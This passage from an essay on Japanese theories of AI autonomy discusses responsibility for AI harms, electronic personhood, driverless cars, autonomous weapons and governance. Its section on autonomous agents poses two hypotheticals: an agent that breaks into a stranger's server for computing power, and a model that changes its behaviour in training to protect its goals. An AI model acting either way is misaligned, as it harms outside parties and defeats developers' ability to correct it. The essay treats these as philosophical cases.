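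Harashima also thinks the problem is backwards. In his view, meaning comes first, as what matters to a living thing, and people derive symbols from it. Unlike Harashima, Taniguchi tries to understand communication by building robots that have bodies and take in information from the real world, a method he found missing from fundamental informatics.

Suppose two robots handle cups and balls, sort them by feel and sound, and agree on a name for each group. No engineer has told them what the names mean. If these names have meaning for the robots, then meaning does not require self-production. Harashima's general reply to machine learning is that people outside the system determine how it learns. But a child doesn't choose how she learns either, since much of it depends on genes she inherited. The school therefore has to argue from the fact that the child's body grows and repairs itself while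 the robots' bodies do not. It then has to explain why names need such a body to have meaning.

Taniguchi may not want to press the objection. He developed the theory to understand what things mean to people, and he was uneasy when others treated it as a theory for AI and robots. The robots could be good models of how people develop a language even if the names mean nothing to the robots.

In a chapter of the same 2023 volume, Nishida asks in what sense Taniguchi's model describes a system, and relates it to autopoietic systems and to Nishigaki's hierarchy of systems. The question matters because the model covers the whole process that makes communication with symbols possible, so if anything in it sustains itself, it may be the shared language rather than any one robot.

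### AI agents that work on their own

AI systems now work with much less supervision than those Kawashima classified in 2016. An agent that can finish a day's programming work without help has more functional autonomy than one that needs correcting every few minutes. But it is no closer to self-production, because it still makes none of its own hardware.

An agent that did damage nobody had asked for would be harder to classify. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a program running, and the agent breaks into a stranger's server to use its computing power. When asked separately, the agent says that breaking in would be harmful.

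The break-in would show functional autonomy going further than people wanted, which would complicate the claim that AI serves purposes that people set. But a system can do unwanted things without having needs of its own, as a badly programmed lawnmower does when it cuts down the roses. The agent could state a good reason not to break in, but did not act on it. This would count against its personal autonomy on Fischer and Ravizza's account, which requires decisions to respond to reasons, though people also do things they know to be wrong.

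A model that tried to influence its own training would come closer to the school's concerns. During training, developers adjust a model according to how it behaves. A model that could work this out might change its behavior to keep the adjustments from altering its current goals.

Nishigaki says that living things change their own operating rules and machines do not. Such a model would at least begin to blur that contrast. But it would still not produce itself, because the developers would run the training and supply the computers, and if they stopped, the model could not continue the process alone. The goals it was protecting would also have come from earlier training.

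Groups of AI systems may challenge the argument more than any single model does. Kawashima classes each piece of software as allopoietic but accepts that several programs can become autonomous when they interact. His example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs, each protecting its own funds, triggered one another's sales and the Dow Jones average fell by more than 9 per cent within minutes. The autonomy in this case belonged to the market, which he regards as a social system.

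Kawashima also holds that social systems are autopoietic because each communication leads to further communications. This extends self-production well beyond cells, and it raises the question of why messages between AI agents would not also be enough to form an autopoietic system. Kawashima answers that meaning drops out of view while machines exchange signals and reappears only when a human interprets them. But this assumes that nothing means anything to a machine, which the functionalist and the roboticist dispute.

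## What follows for responsibility, vehicles, weapons and AI governance?

In 2016 Kawashima argued that AI systems can't bear responsibility because they lack the autonomy of living things. On this view, the ethics of AI is the ethics of the people around it, and blaming the machine is a mistake that is convenient for whoever built it, sold it or left it running.

The step from self-production to responsibility needs more support. Bacteria produce themselves but aren't responsible for what they do, so self-production isn't enough for responsibility, and it isn't obvious why responsibility should require it.

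One possible reason is that punishment has to hurt. In *人工知能の罪* ("The crimes of artificial intelligence"), Sato discusses the objection that penalties are pointless for an AI that does not feel them as a burden. Engineers could remove a danger by deleting the program after a fatal crash, but a purely preventive measure like this is not punishment, just as scrapping a car with faulty brakes does not punish the car.

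This fits Kawashima's view that only living things have something at stake. But it makes the capacity to suffer the requirement, and suffering might not depend on self-production. The Osaka roboticist Minoru Asada has proposed building robots with an artificial pain circuit, hoping they would learn to recognise pain in others and then avoid causing it. But according to his final project report, robots with a sense of ethics are still too hypothetical for lawyers to plan around.

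Responsibility also involves more than punishment. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three senses of it: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care for a task, and owing others good reasons for what one did. A company can give an AI agent the task of checking invoices, and the agent can produce reasons for rejecting one. But if it wrongly rejects a supplier's invoice and the supplier goes bankrupt, the agent has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Kawashima's inference is therefore most convincing for liability.

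Asada's team ran an experiment that bears on his worry about shifting blame. People repeatedly played a game like the prisoner's dilemma with a robot, and the researchers rigged it to fail. Participants who credited the robot with more capacity to act on its own were less likely to see it as the cause of the failure and tended to see themselves as the cause. Those who credited it with more feelings held it more responsible. The size of the loss made no measurable difference. These are correlations from one game, but they suggest that apparent emotion shifts blame onto a machine more than apparent competence does. That would support Kawashima's 2016 warning about personifying machines.

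### Companies and electronic persons

Companies are an obvious difficulty for Kawashima, because courts routinely order them to pay damages even though they have no metabolism. If the law can treat a company as a person, it may be able to treat a car as one too.

Kawashima says that AI differs from juridical persons as well as natural ones. This may be because Kawashima treats social systems as autopoietic. A company could count as autopoietic, since its orders, invoices and board decisions keep producing further ones while its employees come and go.

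This doesn't quite work, because Kawashima also counts a deflationary spiral and an online pile-on as social systems, and neither can be sued. Companies can bear responsibility because they own assets, keep records and have directors whom a court can question. The law also grants personality quite freely. In Japan a foundation is a legal person, although it is basically a sum of money with a purpose and some people to manage it. Legal status is a practical arrangement that legislators can extend to whatever they find useful, so AI's lack of self-production can't by itself rule it out.

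In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" that compensate for the damage they cause. Kawashima (2019), in *Collective responsibility under AI network*, objects that this would give the status of a person to something that does not produce itself, which misdescribes the machine and creates ethical problems.

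Kawashima's alternative is collective responsibility, in which a group bears responsibility for a harm without tracing it to one person at fault. He thinks networked AI will cause accidents in which nobody can identify the person or organisation to blame. Koichi Hori describes the same problem in *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて*, where he points out that individually sound AI systems can still produce unexpected trouble when they interact, even if every developer has followed the guidelines. For such cases Kawashima wants a system that compensates victims, partly for their sake and partly so that people don't turn against developing and using AI.

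He limits this to cases where no one is clearly at fault. A person or firm that made a clear mistake should answer for it. Otherwise developers and users would grow careless, deliberate wrongdoers would escape blame, and nobody would have much reason to improve the technology. In his grant report, Kawashima describes the result as layers of personal, organisational and collective responsibility, and says that both his theoretical work and public opinion favour it.

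The boundary between the layers could cause trouble, because a firm that pays a fixed levy into a shared fund has an incentive to make its own mistakes hard to find, so that the fund pays. The scheme would need independent investigators with access to the firms' logs. Japan has had a similar no-fault scheme for childbirth since 2009. It pays families of babies born with certain kinds of cerebral palsy, while a separate panel examines what happened in each case. AI accidents are more varied than births, so it would be harder to decide which ones qualify and who should pay in.

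### Asada's case for reconsidering legal status

Asada's project began from the opposite direction. *Legal being*, an outline by JST, which funded the project, says that as machines begin to act in ways their designers didn't expect, current law might place undue responsibility on designers or users and hold back useful technology. The team planned to distinguish three stages of machine autonomy, according to whether a system could set its own aims, rewrite its own programs or perform very complex calculations, and then look for legal arrangements to suit each stage.

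Kawashima is not listed among the researchers or collaborators in the project's final report, or in the member lists of its 2018 annual report. But he knew people in the same circle, and in 2019 he spoke on a panel about law, ethics and robots with Fumio Shimpo and Hiroshi Nakagawa, who later helped run the committee on robot law and ethics that grew out of Asada's work.

Part of the final report reads like a reply to Kawashima's school, although it does not name the school. Asada accepts that a strict biological definition makes it easy to deny machines autonomy, but complains that thinking then stops. He would rather try to design autonomous machines and use the results to re-examine the biological idea. He also argues that free will is a fiction the brain uses to make sense of processes already under way, so human autonomy differs from a machine's only in degree.

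The complaint about thinking is only partly fair, because Kawashima followed his definition with a scheme for compensating victims. The argument from neuroscience is even weaker. If nobody has free will, that is a reason to doubt that people are responsible, but it gives us no reason to hold machines responsible too.

Despite this sympathy for machine autonomy, the project's lawyers found little need for AI personhood at present. They looked at cases on the edge of legal personality, including slaves in Roman law and the constitutional rights of Japan's emperor, and gave three reasons:

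- **Human rights:** The law treats people as persons simply because they were born. If it began to require some essential quality, such as intelligence, some human beings might fail the test.
- **Existing law:** Company law and the law of agency can already handle payment and representation.
- **Abuse:** Owners could use an electronic person as a front to escape their own liabilities.

These reasons are stronger than Kawashima's because they don't depend on a theory of life. His criterion isn't needed to reach the conclusion, although it does avoid the danger to human rights, since a newborn baby and a patient in a coma both produce themselves.

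The two sides could still disagree later. Kawashima's objection applies as long as AI does not produce itself. Asada expects that as machines become more autonomous, their share of responsibility will grow and people will have to redefine human agency too. Some members of the team already wanted to recognise AI as a moral or legal agent without making it a legal person. JST's evaluators agreed in 2021 that AI personhood was premature, but criticised the final report for not explaining the alternative in enough detail.

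### One crash, step by step

Kawashima does not mention vehicles or weapons in his summary of the 2019 volume. His discussion of self-driving cars is in *AI倫理*, the book he wrote with Nishigaki. The rest of this section therefore applies his other work to an invented case.

A driverless taxi in a Japanese city kills a woman on a crossing at dusk. A mapping firm had just updated the crossing's position, a roadside sensor wrongly reported the crossing clear, and the car's camera gave a low probability to the shape of a person holding an umbrella. Each part was working within its specification.

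Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed companies to run level 4 vehicles, which need no driver under specified conditions. The company must have a permit and appoint someone to supervise the service on board or remotely.

Her family needs money first. Under the Automobile Liability Security Act, whoever runs a vehicle for their own benefit, here the taxi company, must pay for deaths and injuries. To avoid liability, the company would have to prove that it took due care, that the vehicle had no defect, and that the victim or a third party was at fault. If nobody was at fault, it can't prove the last condition. Compulsory insurance covers up to 30 million yen for a death.

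For road deaths, Japan already has something close to the no-fault compensation that Kawashima wants. His proposal would make more difference in other cases, such as when a care robot drops a patient because of a similar chain of small errors. Currently, the family would usually have to prove negligence or a defective product. Asada's lawyers likewise propose extending strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless.

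The next question is who should ultimately bear the cost. The taxi company could try to recover money from the manufacturer, but it would generally need to show a defect, and a camera that is right 99.99 per cent of the time may not be defective. Asada's team thinks the law is built around avoiding particular hazards and is poorly suited to machines that behave statistically. Even a fleet much safer than human drivers will eventually kill someone. Kawashima would spread the cost across the operator, carmaker, mapping firm and perhaps the road authority. But if the logs showed, say, that the operator had ignored warnings about the crossing for three weeks, he would blame the operator instead.

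Making the taxi an electronic person would help very little. In Matsuura's project, responsibility is a relation in which someone owes somebody something in return for something, and the relation holds only if the debtor can deliver. The taxi could pay only if people put money or insurance in its name. They can do that without making it a person, and making it one might protect the owner from paying anything beyond that.

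Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Because nobody was driving and the Penal Code's negligence offences apply to individuals, not companies, prosecutors would need to find an engineer or manager whose carelessness caused the death. Asada's lawyers suggest adapting deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back charges while a company investigates, explains what happened and fixes the problem.

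Public attitudes seem to fit this fairly well. In an online survey, Asada's team showed people filmed accidents involving a self-driving car, a conversational robot and a powered suit. Respondents held the robots less responsible than the makers and users, and were more inclined to want the makers to apologize and explain than to be punished. Members of the public at a mock trial Matsuura's group held over a self-driving crash also mostly placed responsibility on the manufacturer or the passenger. Few people in either study seemed to want what the European Parliament had proposed.

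### Choosing a target and answering for it

Functional autonomy in weapons also comes in several kinds. A 2021 textbook definition, reproduced by the academic publisher IGI Global, separates deciding which classes of object to attack from selecting a particular target. According to the textbook, many weapons could already select targets without an operator, but none could decide for itself which classes to attack.

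Kurihara (2025), in *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット*, sorts weapons by whether a person pulls the trigger. Among those a person fires, some remain under that person's direct control, while others are mostly automated after firing. He argues that Japan should basically use AI for judgement as well as sensing, because other countries will, though he worries about errors and manipulated inputs. His argument supports giving weapons more functional autonomy, but it does not establish who should be responsible for what they do.

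Nishino's *自律型兵器による戦争犯罪に対する戦闘員の刑事責任*, a paper on war crimes and autonomous weapons, describes the Libyan government's use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020 against the retreating vehicles of a rival force. This may have been the first time an autonomous weapon killed people without a human decision. Ueno's *ロボット兵器の自律性に関する一考察* (2019), a study published by Japan's naval staff college, describes a broader shift in robotic weapons from automation to autonomy.

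Suppose a commander launches a drone to attack military trucks along a road, and it hits an ambulance. The drone selected the ambulance, but people decided that trucks were targets, chose the road and judged the software good enough. On Kawashima's view, those people would still be responsible. The commander would be to blame if she knew that ambulances used the road, and the developer if it had hidden poor test results.

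If neither had done anything wrong, the victims could still be compensated under collective responsibility, most naturally by the state that used the drone. But collective responsibility could not justify convicting anyone of a war crime, which normally requires intent or something close to it. Kawashima's scheme therefore deals better with accidents than with crimes, which are mostly what worry critics of autonomous weapons.

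Countries negotiating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have accepted a principle much like his. The guiding principles they endorsed in 2019 keep humans responsible for using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The countries later gave their expert group until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement.

The amount of human control needed is far more contentious. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves open what is appropriate. In a 2022 paper, China described unacceptable weapons as those that combine several features, including that nobody can control them during the mission or stop them once started. A drone that selected its own targets but had an off switch could fall outside that description.

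### Human-centred principles and distorted autonomy

The Japanese government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and fairness with accountability and transparency. The government adopted them in March 2019, and a communications ministry panel added guidelines on using AI that August.

Kawashima (2019), in *"Human Orientation" in an AI society*, examines the panel's draft, focusing on its fairness principle, part of which concerned human intervention in AI decisions. Kawashima argues that when a judgement seriously affects people's lives, humans must take ethical responsibility for it and not pass that responsibility to the machine. In Kawashima's view, each person is a unique, self-producing being, so others of the same kind should answer for decisions about them.

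This is a claim about who has to answer for the decision, and it would apply even if the software did most of the work. It doesn't show that people make better or fairer decisions than software. Still, adding a person is not enough. A loan officer who signs off on 300 automated recommendations a day can't really judge them. Kawashima's own theory explains the danger, since from the bank's viewpoint she is a replaceable part that keeps the loans moving.

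He also wants fairness to include preventing social exclusion, and his 2021 book describes how exclusion could arise. Society and technology now work as one system, in which people's words and actions become data, machines pass the data on, and the results prompt further actions. No single person or company controls it. Kawashima warns that when AI enters this process, it can give society a distorted autonomy that shuts some people out.

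For example, lenders might use software that marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. A woman who took three years off to care for her father is refused a car loan, and without a car she can't take the jobs that would repair her record. Her longer gap then enters the data for the next version of the software. Each lender may be following its own rules in good faith, so it would be difficult to blame an individual, much as in the taxi crash. But the remedy would have to be different, because compensating her once would not stop the system from refusing her again.

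Kawashima does not think people are helpless against this. In a 2018 chapter he argued that AI cannot directly operate a person's mind, because each mind still produces its own thoughts, and that individual ethics is the basis for ethics at the level of society. That is true in his theory's terms, but it may be too reassuring, because a feed or a chatbot can still influence what people think by choosing what they see.

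Japan's later guidelines have kept much of the human-centred language. In its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which first appeared in 2024 and merged several earlier sets, the government asks firms to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, to consider human judgement in the interest of fairness, and to avoid leaving vulnerable people behind. These requests are close to Kawashima's concerns, but they also follow directly from the 2019 guidelines and don't depend on his theory of life.

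The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mainly encourages research and use. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to firms, but it sets no fines for AI misuse and creates no compensation fund. Asada's project had some influence on policy through the economy ministry's *Governance Innovation* work, which took up the need for liability rules suited to AI. The Act does not provide those rules, so the family of the patient the care robot dropped would still have to rely on ordinary civil and product liability law.
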